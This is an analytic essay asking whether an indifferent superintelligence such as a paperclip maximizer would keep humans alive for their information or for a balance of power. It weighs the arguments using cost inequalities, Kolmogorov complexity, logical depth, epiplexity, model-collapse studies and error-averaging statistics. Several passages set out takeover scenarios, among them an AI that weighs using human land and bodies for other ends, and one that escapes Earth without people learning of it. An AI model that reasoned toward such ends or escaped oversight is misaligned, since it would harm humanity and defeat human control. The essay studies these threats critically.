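# Would a superintelligence keep humans for their information or for the sake of balance?

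## What an argument for keeping humans has to show

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It could, for instance, design a steel mill better than any engineering firm and negotiate for the land better than its owner. Many writers expect humanity to fare badly under a superintelligence that has no regard for people. A smaller group argues that even such a system would keep humanity alive for its own purposes, either because humans provide information it could not get elsewhere, or because it would do better in a world where species, or rival powers, stay in some kind of balance. If they are right, human survival does not depend entirely on solving the hard problem of giving the system good values, because its own interests would protect people.

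The standard example in this literature is a system that wants only paperclips, meaning that it ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain and picks the actions it expects to produce the most. It neither likes nor dislikes humans. Paperclips are its terminal goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. It can have only an instrumental reason to want anything else, which is a reason based on serving another goal. For example, it wants a steel mill because it can make paperclips from the steel.

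The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any terminal goal, even one that seems too silly for a great intelligence. If it is true, the paperclip system could out-think every living physicist and still have no goal except making paperclips. Philosophers dispute the thesis, but those who argue for keeping humans mostly grant it. Their arguments are interesting largely because they are meant to give even the paperclip system a reason to keep humans.

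They also borrow the idea of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different terminal goals would pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources. *Instrumental convergence* compares a paperclip maximizer with a diamond maximizer. An observer who cannot tell which of the two he is facing can still predict that it will try to get more matter, energy and computation. This is normally a reason for pessimism, since people consist of matter and live on land that has other uses. Keeping people therefore has an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same matter, energy or time. For the paperclip maximizer, the opportunity cost of a wheat field that feeds a village is the number of clips it could have made by covering the field with solar panels. Writers who expect humans to survive try to use convergence in their favor by arguing that preserving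 humanity is also a means to nearly every goal.

### Five conditions

Suppose someone claims that the paperclip system would keep humans for instrumental reasons. The claim holds only if five things are true:

1. Humans serve one of the system's goals.
2. Nothing else serves that goal better.
3. The gain exceeds the cost of keeping humans and the risk they pose.
4. The cheapest way to get the gain leaves people alive and free.
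5. All this stays true as the system grows stronger.

A farmer deciding whether to keep his horse has to check the same things. Suppose the horse's ploughing is worth £500 a year to him, its feed and shoeing cost £300, and its pasture would earn him £100 if he grew wheat there instead. Keeping the horse leaves him £100 a year better off, so he keeps it.

If the farmer gives up arable farming for beekeeping, he has nothing to plough and gets rid of the horse. He also sells the horse if a neighbour with a tractor offers to do the ploughing for £350. The ploughing is still worth £500 and the horse still costs only £400, but the tractor is cheaper. An animal can therefore lose its place even while it is profitable. Danger can also make the horse not worth keeping. If it kicks, and each year brings a one-in-ten chance of an injury that would cost the farmer £2,000, the expected yearly cost of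 the horse rises by £200 to £600, which is more than the ploughing is worth.

In general, let V be what the service is worth, S the full cost of getting it from the best substitute, and K the full cost of keeping the horse, with upkeep, opportunity cost and expected damage all counted in. The farmer gains V − K with the horse, V − S with the substitute, and nothing if he does without. He keeps the horse only if

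K < min(V, S).

With the tractor available, K is 400 and the smaller of V and S is 350, so the horse fails the test. If getting rid of the animal costs some amount D, the farmer saves D by keeping it, and the test becomes K < min(V, S) + D. For a horse, D is small. For humans, it could be the damage from a war. An argument that humans hold irreplaceable information is meant to show that V and S are large, and an argument from a balance of power is meant to show that D is large.

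The inequality doesn't account for how the horse lives. Suppose the farmer values the horse's bloodline but has no use for its labour. He has good reason to preserve the line, but he can do that with frozen semen for a fraction of the price of keeping a stallion. The inequality also applies to only one date, so a horse worth keeping this year may not be worth keeping next year, when the price of tractors halves.

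Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, argue that an AI would keep humanity only if humans were the best way to satisfy some preference, and that for almost any preference they are not. They make this case in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cite chess, where a human paired with an AI beats a lone human but loses to the AI alone, and medicine, where doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself. These are fair examples of labour and judgement, which a machine can also supply. They are weaker evidence about a system that wants facts about human beings, because it is not so clear what could replace humans as a source of those facts.

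The same page warns that people tend to start from an outcome they like, a world with humans in it, and then look for a reason why an AI might want it too. Such wishful arguments can be sound, but the habit is common enough to justify writing out the premises and testing them one at a time.

A companion page, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, works through the example of an AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical, but the AI could use the same atoms to make far more symmetrical objects. Even an AI that specifically valued human symmetry would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and house the copies with as few resources as possible. The page's real-world parallel is the chicken. Hens are useful because people currently have no more efficient way to make eggs. Factory farms keep them in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way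 to get the most eggs, and breeders have replaced the hens of a thousand years ago with faster layers. Cattle may lose even this much security, since several startups are trying to make beef without them. Usefulness has kept chickens in existence, an outcome many pessimists don't expect for humans, but it has done very little for how chickens live. Their treatment improves when people care about chickens and not only about eggs.

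### "They will need us"

The idea that machines would keep humans because they need them is older than the computer. Samuel Butler proposed it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he sent to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving faster than plants and animals and would one day dominate the earth. Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler thought humans would probably be better off, because the machines would depend on them. People would feed and repair the machines, dispose of dead ones and, above all, help produce new ones, since machines could not reproduce without them.

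The letter is partly a joke (it has a footnote on the evolution of the tobacco pipe), but its argument is clear enough to test. Butler named a specific service that humans would provide, reproducing the machines, and gave a reason to think that nothing else could then do it. He argued that the machines would be kind to humans because people treat livestock "on the whole, with great kindness", and he added that meat-eating had made the lower animals happier on balance. Modern poultry farming makes this the weakest step. Butler conceded that the dependence would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, and he noted that machinery was already helping to make machinery. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, so the argument evidently did not reassure him.

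He later made the machines' dependence on humans seem more lasting. His novel *Erewhon* suggests that humans could be part of the machines' reproductive system, just as the humble bee is part of the clover's even though the two are entirely separate creatures. But a superintelligence, unlike clover, could look for a more efficient substitute.

In 2012 Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, looked for better versions. He was preparing a survey of proposed responses to the risk, with a category called "They Will Need Us" for claims that AI poses little danger because it will always need something humans have. The category held only Butler's letter and the philosopher J. R. Lucas's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human minds are not machines. Sotala was sure he had heard the claim more often, so he asked readers online for other examples.

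The replies gave him few useful reasons. One reader objected that Lucas's argument, even if it were sound, would give an AI no reason to keep anyone alive. A machine need not care that it cannot prove some sentence of arithmetic that humans can see is true. Another reader passed on two reasons from an interview with the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge said that it is very hard to remove every dependence on earlier forms of life, and that humans would be a kind of backup, since they would build machines again if all the existing ones disappeared. A third reader suggested that superintelligences would study their own origins to understand what aliens they might meet, an idea close to the later arguments from information.

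Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser opened a draft of their survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, to public comment for a week that November. The version that Sotala and Yampolskiy published in 2015 lists three kinds of reason for doing nothing about the risk: that advanced AI is too distant to worry about, that it poses little danger, and that human extinction would not matter. That list has no separate heading for the argument that machines would need humans.

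### Irreplaceable, or merely worth trading with

Sotala asked for arguments that an AI that destroyed humanity would lose something essentially irreplaceable. He excluded the popular argument that an AI would gain more from trading with humans than from destroying them, because he already had enough sources for it. The two arguments are easy to confuse, but they fail in different ways.

The trade argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from exchange even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose the paperclip system can use an hour to make 10,000 clips or inspect 1,000 crates of them, while a human can make 10 clips or inspect 10 crates. The system gives up 10 clips of production for each crate it inspects, while the human gives up only one. If the system gives the human 5 clips per crate, the human gets 50 clips an hour instead of 10,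 and the system gives up 50 clips instead of the 100 it would lose by inspecting those crates itself. Both would still gain if the system were a million times faster, provided the two still gave up different numbers of clips per crate.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* uses this kind of reasoning to argue that people will not be replaced as horses were, because they are far from perfect substitutes for AI systems and so can specialise and trade with them. The discussion beneath it raises the objection that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough pay to eat. In the example, suppose the land and energy that keep the human alive for an hour could have produced 200 clips. The system would gain 50 clips from the trade but forgo 200 by leaving those resources with the human, so it would do better to take them.

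Something like this happened to horses. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. Clark points out that all of them could have stayed employed at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. The trade argument therefore needs a further premise, that humans continue to own the resources they live on and the system cannot or will not take them. It also requires that the system cannot replace humans with a better trading partner.

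An argument from irreplaceability does not have this weakness. If nothing else can supply what humans supply, then S in the inequality has no upper limit, and the system cannot save anything by switching. The argument then depends entirely on V, so it must show that what humans supply is valuable to the system. Its supporters sometimes overlook this step, but something can be unique without being valuable, as fingerprints are to the paperclip system.

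### Letters to a future AI

From 2017 on, several writers began to address their arguments to the machine instead of to other people, hoping that a future AI would read them early in its development. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017) offered "several instrumental reasons" why exterminating humanity would not be in an AI's interest, and he entered it for a prize in AI alignment. By the revision of September 2021, he had collected around forty arguments, most of them similar to Pascal's wager: a small chance that humans turn out to matter a great deal outweighs the small burden of keeping them. He meant the message to work even on a paperclip maximizer, but he wrote it mainly for what he called a Young AI, a system that has begun to improve itself and is not yet superintelligent. Such a system could more plausibly learn something from the text, but it is an open question whether it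 would still accept the arguments as it became more capable.

In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published an open letter giving reasons to preserve humanity, addressed to a superintelligence that is indifferent to people but could use their atoms for something else. The reasons ranged from keeping options open to earning the good opinion of other powerful agents. One reply, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, listed reasons not to preserve humanity. It granted that some of the letter's arguments were valid reasons to keep some humans, but not nearly as many as are alive now. This objection applies to most of the arguments. A few thousand people on a reservation might serve as a sample or a gesture of goodwill about as well as eight billion would, and they would use far fewer resources.

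Chakrabarti (2025), who did not help write the letter, revised it and kept some passages word for word. The new version asks the AI to spare the ecosystem as well as the people in it. It also adds the argument that meaning-making minds seem to be rare in the universe, and that humans may handle information in a way that differs from the AI's and complements it.

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* gives the most developed argument from information, though its author calls it speculative and asks for serious criticism. It starts from the premise that more intelligence helps with nearly any goal, and equates intelligence with skill at compressing complex data. It then argues that complexity no one has simulated is scarce in the universe and that humanity is an especially rich source of it, so a superintelligence would want to leave humanity intact.

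Arguments from balance draw on ecology and international politics. Some compare humans and AI to species that benefit each other, as bees and clover do. Others suppose a world of several human and artificial powers, none of which can destroy another without unacceptable losses of its own. Another version gives the system a goal that scores the world by how well every species does, which rules out driving any of them extinct. A system with that goal would need no instrumental reason to keep humans, but the paperclip system lacks it, and someone would have to build the goal in.

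## Humans as a source of complexity that cannot be computed

The arguments that a superintelligence would keep humans for their information depend on humans supplying something it could not work out for itself. Two online essays make this case most fully, one starting from an account of what intelligence is and the other from the limits of prediction.

### Intelligence as compression

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* treats learning as compression, which means replacing a long record with a short description that still yields the record. A year of tide times for one harbour fills a booklet, for example. Someone who knows how the moon and sun pull on the water can replace most of the booklet with a formula, and can then predict next year's tides too. The essay describes ChatGPT in the same way, as a compressed internet whose answers are a kind of decompression. The argument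 then runs as follows:

1. Almost any system will want more intelligence, meaning more skill at compressing data about the world.
2. To improve this skill, a system needs complex data that it has not yet compressed.
3. Simulation cannot supply such data, because a simulation only unfolds patterns that the system already has.
4. Complexity that nobody has simulated is scarce, and humanity is its richest known deposit.
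5. A system that humans cannot threaten will therefore preserve them, and will interfere with them as little as possible to keep the data clean.

The paperclip maximizer illustrates the last step. As it spreads through space, it might meet a rival that turns everything into screwdrivers. Some pattern in human civilisation might help it win, and it would lose that pattern if it destroyed humanity. The author ranks this motive below the system's own survival. Once it was safe, the system would slip away from Earth, build its factories elsewhere and leave an observer behind, perhaps without people ever learning that it had escaped.

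The author's evidence that respect for complexity grows with power is that people protect the Nicobar islanders from outside contact and sterilise Mars probes. The probes are the closer match to keeping humans for their information, since microbes from Earth could spoil the search for life on Mars. But both examples are of human behaviour, and humans may also protect the islanders because they care about them.

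A commenter asked how likely it was that a free and happy society would be the best arrangement of matter for producing novelty. Humans forced to invent things, an engineered species or a well-designed chaotic machine might produce more. The author replied that interference would contaminate the data, as happens when a language model learns from text that other language models wrote. This is a good answer for a system that wants to know how undisturbed humans behave. But the paperclip maximizer wants whatever will help it against its rival, and experiments are often a faster way to find that than observation. Biologists, for example, learn what a gene does by breeding mice without it. So even if the argument protected people from extinction, it would not clearly protect their freedom.

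### The map and the territory

*AI Needs Us* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It assumes that a superintelligence would want to learn as much as possible, because it would already have achieved most of its other aims and because knowledge gives it power. The essay argues that any model it built of humanity, however good, would leave something out, as every map of a city does. It adds that the shortest program able to reproduce a human life might be as long as the life, that there may be no faster way to learn human society's future than to let it happen, and that chaos makes that future hard to predict. The essay concludes that a superintelligence would keep humans to go on learning from them.

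Every map leaves out details, which is why maps are useful. No map of a gravel pit shows every pebble, but nobody preserves gravel pits for that reason. The essay therefore has to show that the details missing from the system's model of humans would be worth having.

The LessWrong user denreik makes a more concrete claim, that most human information exists only as connections between neurons. People write down very little of what they know, so most of it would be lost if they all died. This is plausible, though denreik offers no measurement. Even if the information exists nowhere else, the paperclip system would have a reason to keep humans only if it had some use for that information.

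denreik does suggest one. An AI trained on human writing has probably absorbed human errors and biases, and it could study people in order to find and correct them. That at least names a task. But the task comes to an end when the system has corrected the errors, and denreik mentions that the system might instead delete whatever human faults had influenced.

### Kolmogorov complexity

*AI Needs Us* relies on a precise measure of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and then stops. In symbols,

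C(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

where x is the string, p is a program, and U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The choice of computer hardly matters. As Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, explain, one universal computer can run another's programs through a translator of fixed length, so the two scores never differ by more than a constant.

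The string "01" repeated a thousand times has low complexity because a very short program can print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^k strings of n bits has a complexity below n − k.

A novel of 500,000 characters, at eight bits per character, takes up 4,000,000 bits. English is repetitive, so ordinary software can compress it. If the compressed file takes 1,200,000 bits and the program for unpacking it takes another 100,000, the novel's complexity is at most 1,300,000 bits. By the counting argument, with k = 20, a string of 4,000,000 coin tosses has less than a one in a million chance of a complexity below 3,999,980 bits. The coin tosses are therefore almost certainly more than three times as complex as the novel, although nobody could learn anything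 from them.

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, concludes in *Complexity in the Universe* that information content measures randomness. He notes that an organised object usually contains less information than a random one of the same length, because it has to work or make sense. Much of the information in a genome reflects accidents of evolution that could just as well have gone another way.

A system seeking Kolmogorov complexity would thus have much better sources than people. In his 2013 talk *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett estimated that each square metre of the Earth's surface radiates about 10^30 bits of entropy into space every year, while people worldwide record about 10^21 bits of digital information. By this measure, one square metre of ground emits about a billion times as much information as humanity records. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* describes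 stars as lacking in complexity, so it must use the word in a different sense.

### Logical depth

Bennett's own proposal, logical depth, comes closer to what the essays need. An object's logical depth is roughly the time its shortest program takes to run. If that program is the most plausible explanation of the object, its running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

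A program slightly longer than the shortest one may run much faster, so the exact definition of depth also takes such programs into account. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself*, Bennett (2012) calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. Any story in which the object arose quickly then contains s bits of unexplained coincidence. With s = 20, believing such a story is like believing that a fair coin came up tails twenty times in a row.

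A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. Coin tosses are shallow too, since their shortest program just lists them. The second million digits of pi may be deep, because the obvious short program must also calculate the first million, but Bennett notes that this is unproven. He regards a fossil as deep because it makes sense only as the product of a long evolution. An old rock can be shallow if a quick simulation could reproduce its history. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) calls life the presumed prime example of great depth.

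Depth helps the argument for keeping humans because it obeys what Bennett calls a slow growth law, under which a fast process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with low probability. A superintelligence therefore could not produce a deep object from scratch with little computation. Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, describes depth as a replacement cost. If a mass extinction wiped out the genetic code for vertebrate eyes, nature would need a vast number of animal lifetimes to evolve them again. Bennett similarly argues that the value of a message lies in the work it saves its receiver, and in his 2013 talk he tentatively proposed depth as a standard for what civilisation ought to preserve.

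Depth does not imply that many people, or any living ones, have to survive. Copying an object barely changes its depth, so a flask full of bacteria is hardly deeper than the single bacterium they all came from. Bennett says that even one DNA molecule contains evidence of a long history, and elsewhere he counts a dead body among complex objects. He responds to the problem of copies by saying that people's experiences overlap very little, so each death destroys something unique. When an audience member asked whether the same was true of trees, Bennett guessed that individuality fades somewhere between humans and bacteria.

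Depth also does not guarantee usefulness. A nuclear weapon is complex, as Bennett admits, and *An Algorithmic Approach to Information and Meaning* (2011) describes a machine that does so much work on a random input that the random computation looks meaningful. Bennett's narrower concept of wisdom fits the purpose better. He calls an object wise if it is deep and also makes a large, interesting family of other deep objects easy to compute. A complete table of which computer programs eventually stop would be wise, because it would settle a huge range of mathematical questions. Humanity would be valuable to the paperclip maximizer if humanity were wise about the problems the maximizer faces, such as how to beat a rival that makes screwdrivers, but neither essay gives evidence that it is.

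### What a limited observer can learn

A more recent measure captures the idea of a rich source of patterns better than either of these. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define epiplexity as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Take all the programs P that assign probabilities to the data X and finish within a fixed time, and choose the one that minimises

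length of P + expected value of log₂(1/P(X)).

The length of the program P is the number of bits needed to describe the patterns in the data. The other term is the number of bits still needed to record what those patterns fail to predict. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the program that makes the sum of the two terms smallest. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity because no pattern helps predict them, and a string of zeros has almost none because its pattern takes very few bits to describe.

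Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks on different kinds of data to estimate epiplexity, the amount of structure in the data. Web text had the most, ahead of records of chess games. A set of small images had the least, since over 99 per cent of the information in them was random. This gives some support to the claim that humans are a rich source of patterns, but the structure that epiplexity measures may be irrelevant to a given task.

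Keeping more people would also bring diminishing returns in information. For data that follow the usual learning curves, Finzi and colleagues calculate that the extractable structure in a dataset of size N grows in proportion to N^(1−β) when computing power is unlimited, where β describes how quickly errors fall as a model sees more data. If β is 0.3, a thousand times as much data contains only about 126 times as much structure. If observations of people follow the same pattern, eight billion people would teach the system about 126 times as much as eight million would, but keeping them would take about a thousand times the resources.

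The same research is evidence against the premise that simulation teaches nothing new. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. They soon learned all there was to learn from rule 15, but made no progress on rule 30 because its results looked random to them. They kept improving on rule 54 and built up a good deal of structure. All three rules are equally short, so the computation itself had created something to learn. The program AlphaZero also discovered superhuman chess strategies by playing against itself, given only the rules.

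The premise does have a sound core, which information theorists call the data processing inequality. Let W be some part of the world, X what a system has observed of it, and Y anything the system calculates from X. Writing I for the information that one quantity carries about another,

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Calculation can make the observations easier to use, but it cannot add information about W to them. Self-play, for example, would not reveal what the cook in Lyon puts in her soup. When the system's existing data do not determine such facts, it can only get them from outside.

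### Irreducible and chaotic processes

*AI Needs Us* argues that a superintelligence would need to keep observing humans because it could not calculate what they will do. The argument rests partly on computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no method of finding its state after n steps is substantially faster than going through the steps. Eclipses are reducible, since an astronomer can work out the date of one in 2100 without tracing the moon's position on every night until then. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that such shortcuts usually do not exist. Mathematicians have confirmed this for particular cellular automata, such as rule 110, but *AI Needs Us* only suggests that humans are likely to be irreducible too.

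The essay also treats irreducibility and incompressibility as the same property. Rule 110 takes only a few bits to write down, yet its behaviour has no general shortcut. A list of coin tosses cannot be compressed, but printing it is easy. Irreducibility means that steps cannot be skipped, but they can still be run faster. A computer that went through the same steps a thousand times faster than people do would reach the result before them. If humans were irreducible and nothing more, a fast enough simulation with the right starting point could stand in for them.

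In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so it is very hard to know the starting point accurately enough to predict what follows. Suppose that each collision on a snooker table multiplies an error in a ball's position by ten. To predict the position to within a centimetre after nine collisions, a player would have to know the starting position to within a billionth of a centimetre, about a tenth of the width of an atom. Measuring the start a million times more precisely would let the player predict only six more collisions. *AI Needs Us* cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry in which the gravity of a person standing beside the table matters by the ninth collision, and every elementary particle in the universe matters by the 56th.

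A superintelligence probably could not predict the exact course of human history far ahead, and more computing power would not change that. Bennett imagines a computer far more powerful than any that physics seems to allow and concludes that it still could not predict the weather on a given day next year, because tiny quantum events grow into large differences. It could, however, quickly calculate the probabilities of different outcomes.

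### Good enough for the purpose

For many purposes, probabilities are enough. An insurer cannot tell which of its drivers will crash this year, but it can set premiums that cover the claims. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, which has about 10^25 molecules. Each follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet an engineer can still forecast the room's temperature well enough to choose a heater.

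Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for the same effect in cellular automata. They grouped the cells into blocks, kept only a summary of each block, and checked whether the summaries followed a rule of their own. This worked for 240 of the 256 simplest automata. Rule 146, for instance, produces a complicated pattern that looks random. They divided its row into blocks of three cells and recorded only whether each block was full, meaning that all three cells were 1. The summaries followed a very simple rule, in which a block stays full only if the blocks on both sides are also full. We can therefore predict, without following the individual cells, that a run of nine full blocks will lose one block at each end every round and disappear after five rounds, or fifteen steps of the original automaton.

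Even rule 110 has a predictable summary, but the prediction is trivial because the summary goes blank after one step. These systems also have very simple rules, and human society may not. The experiments show that irreducible systems can be predictable in outline, but not that the outline will always include what an observer cares about.

*AI Needs Us* answers the objection by arguing that a coarse model of the economy might work well until a small innovation or cultural shift upset it, and that rare events often matter most in complex systems. This is a fair point about forecasting, but it does not help the case for keeping humans, because human surprises can upset the system's plans only if there are humans around to cause them. If the paperclip maximizer wants forecasts of human behaviour only so that it can deal with humans, it could get rid of the humans and would then no longer need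 the forecasts.

A commenter on the essay suggested that studying humans could help a system predict other AIs it might meet in space, and the civilisations that built them. But this would mostly require general knowledge of how such civilisations develop, and forecasting the exact course of one human life would add very little.

### The digits of pi

Another commenter objected that the reasoning in *AI Needs Us* proves too much. The only way to know more digits of pi is to compute them, so a system devoted to maximal learning would have to build ever larger computers, and it could make them from the atoms in human bodies. The essay would have to show that studying humans is a better use of those atoms, but the commenter pointed out that it contains nothing about priorities.

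The author replied that a system can become superintelligent only if it values learning about increasingly complex things. It would therefore prefer to study humanity, which is more complex than pi.

The reply correctly ranks humanity above the digits of pi on Kolmogorov's measure. A program that prints the first trillion digits of pi needs only a short recipe and the number of digits, which takes 40 bits to write down. A full record of human history would surely need a far longer program. But the same measure ranks a series of coin tosses above a record of human history of the same length, so a system that preferred complexity in this sense would choose coin tosses over humanity. Epiplexity, which measures learnable structure, gives the author a better answer. Coin tosses contain nothing to learn, and the digits of pi probably contain little, because they look random until an observer finds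 the recipe, and after that almost nothing is left to learn. A system that preferred learnable structure would choose humanity over both.

The author still has to explain why a superintelligence would have this preference. It could have learned about complex things while becoming intelligent without valuing that learning for its own sake. A student may work through increasingly hard mathematics to become an actuary and then never open another textbook. The reply also compares humanity only with pi. In a further comment, the objector argued that the most interesting things are those made to be interesting. Humanity was not designed that way, so a superintelligence could make things that would suit almost any purpose better, including being worth studying. The comment does not show that such things would contain the same information about the world, but a system that simply likes complexity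 has no reason to require that.

The objection mostly does not apply to *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, because the paper treats knowledge as a means to an end. The paperclip maximizer would compute pi to as many digits as its machines require and then stop. It would likewise stop studying humans once it expected to gain more paperclips by using their land than by observing them for another year.

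## Whether other sources could supply the same information

Even while the paperclip maximizer still wanted to learn, it would compare humans with its other sources of information. Humans could provide data, such as books, conversations and chess games, and opinions that may differ from its own. If machines could provide the same things with fewer resources, humans would not be worth keeping for their information, however valuable it was.

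### Models that learn from other models

The best-known evidence that AI needs human data comes from experiments on model collapse, the deterioration of AI models trained on the output of earlier models. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 sentences, one of which contains the word "widdershins". It then uses the word about once in a thousand sentences, and writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains "widdershins", in which case neither the successor nor any later model can learn the word.

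Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that in an idealised version of this process every alternative but one eventually disappears. Rare ones tend to go first. They also trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. The first model scored 34, and later ones did 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, the damage was minor.

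In most experiments of this kind, researchers discarded the old data at each step, whereas people who build AI systems usually keep it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two practices by training series of small language models on children's stories. The error rose from one generation to the next when each model learned only from its predecessor's stories, but stayed level or fell when each model learned from the original stories and all those generated since.

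For a simple statistical model that fits a linear relationship to noisy data, they worked out the error exactly. If the first model has error c, the nth model has error

c × n

when each new dataset replaces the last, and

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

when the data accumulate. The sum in brackets never reaches 1.65. After a hundred generations, the error is therefore 100 times the original in the first case and only 1.63 times in the second. The hundredth batch makes up just one per cent of the pile, so its noise hardly matters. The originals are essential, though. When an entirely synthetic dataset grows at the same rate, the error still rises without limit, if slowly.

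*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) distinguishes two remedies for collapse, keeping the historical data and regularly adding new real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used only the first, and it kept their language models from deteriorating without any new data from living people. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable for models that train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that stability depends on a sufficiently high proportion of real data, so an archive has to remain a large enough part of the mix. An archive may also be an imperfect remedy. Image models trained on photographs of faces still got slowly worse when the original photographs stayed in the training data, and they stopped drawing details such as glasses.

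Shumailov and colleagues call for both preserving the originals and continuing to collect text that no language model wrote. A company that sells chatbots needs the new text because its customers in 2040 will ask about the events and slang of 2040. If the paperclip maximizer had killed everyone, it would not have this reason to collect new text, because there would be no new slang to learn.

Real data also need not come from humans. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in models that generate the shapes of drug molecules, where the original data were records of molecules. In their main experiment, the original data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and this fixed set still kept the later models steady.

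### Learning without human examples

Errors build up in these experiments because each model treats its predecessor's output as true. Self-play has a safeguard against this. When AlphaZero played chess against itself, the rules determined who won, so bad ideas lost games however often the program tried them. It also learned concepts that do not appear in human games. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes how Schut and colleagues extracted such concepts and taught some of them to four elite grandmasters, whose performance then improved.

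Self-play has since spread beyond board games. In some recent reasoning systems, a language model sets itself programming problems, tries to solve them, and learns from the results of running the code. Software can similarly check a formal mathematical proof line by line. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades.

These systems relied on human data to different degrees. AlphaZero needed no human games, old or new, but chess has complete rules that fit on a page. The language models behind the reasoning systems and the proofs first learned from a vast archive of human writing. Their success shows that a system can go well beyond that archive without new human answers to copy, but not that it could have succeeded without the archive.

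A paperclip maximizer could check most of what it needs to know by experiment. It could test whether a new alloy bends and count the clips a factory makes. People are much harder to replace as judges of human reactions, such as whether a joke is funny, but the system would need some reason to care about jokes.

### What a second opinion is worth

Humans might still be useful as advisers, because a group whose members make different mistakes can be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose an ore seam lies 100 metres down, and two surveyors estimate its depth at 90 and 114 metres. They are wrong by 10 and 14 metres, but their average, 102, is wrong by only 2. If the first surveyor had estimated 110 metres, that estimate would still have been wrong by 10, but the average would have been wrong by 12 because both estimates would have been too high.

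An identity from statistics explains the difference. Let y be the true value, xᵢ the individual estimates and m their average. Then

(m − y)² = average of (xᵢ − y)² − average of (xᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the spread of the estimates. If xᵢ is an estimate, m the average estimate and y the true value, each error xᵢ − y can be written as (xᵢ − m) + (m − y). Squaring and averaging these errors gives the result, because deviations from an average sum to zero and the cross term vanishes. In the example, the average squared error is 148 in both cases. When the surveyors err in opposite directions, the spread is 144, so the squared error of their average is 4. When they err in the same direction, the spread is only 4, so the squared error of their average is 144.

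For a given average error, then, more diversity always helps. But the identity compares the group with its average member, while a superintelligence would want to know whether the group is more accurate than the superintelligence alone. Suppose the system's estimates of depth have an error variance of 0.04, making them typically off by 20 centimetres, while a human's have a variance of 16 and are typically off by 4 metres. A plain average of the two would have a variance of (0.04 + 16)/4 = 4.01, about a hundred times the system's own.

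The system can do better by giving the human less weight. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to one divided by the variance. The human's share is

(1/16) / (1/16 + 1/0.04) = 0.0625 / 25.0625 ≈ 0.25 per cent.

The combined estimate has a variance of 1/25.0625, or about 0.0399, which is about 0.25 per cent lower than the variance of the system's own estimate. The human's opinion therefore has positive but tiny value.

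Asking more people would help a great deal if their errors were independent, and the average of 400 such people would then be as accurate as the system. In practice, people share schooling and rules of thumb, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.1, the variance of the group's average cannot fall below 1.6, however many people the system consults. Consulting all eight billion people would then reduce the system's error variance by about 2.4 per cent.

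A second AI would be a strong competitor to humans as a source of information. If it is as accurate as the first, averaging their estimates reduces the error variance by a fraction (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is 20 per cent. The second AI would be a worse adviser than the single human only if the correlation exceeded 0.995, and worse than all of humanity only if it exceeded about 0.95. Both thresholds assume that humans are much less accurate than the AI, and they would change with the size of that gap.

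### How alike AI systems are

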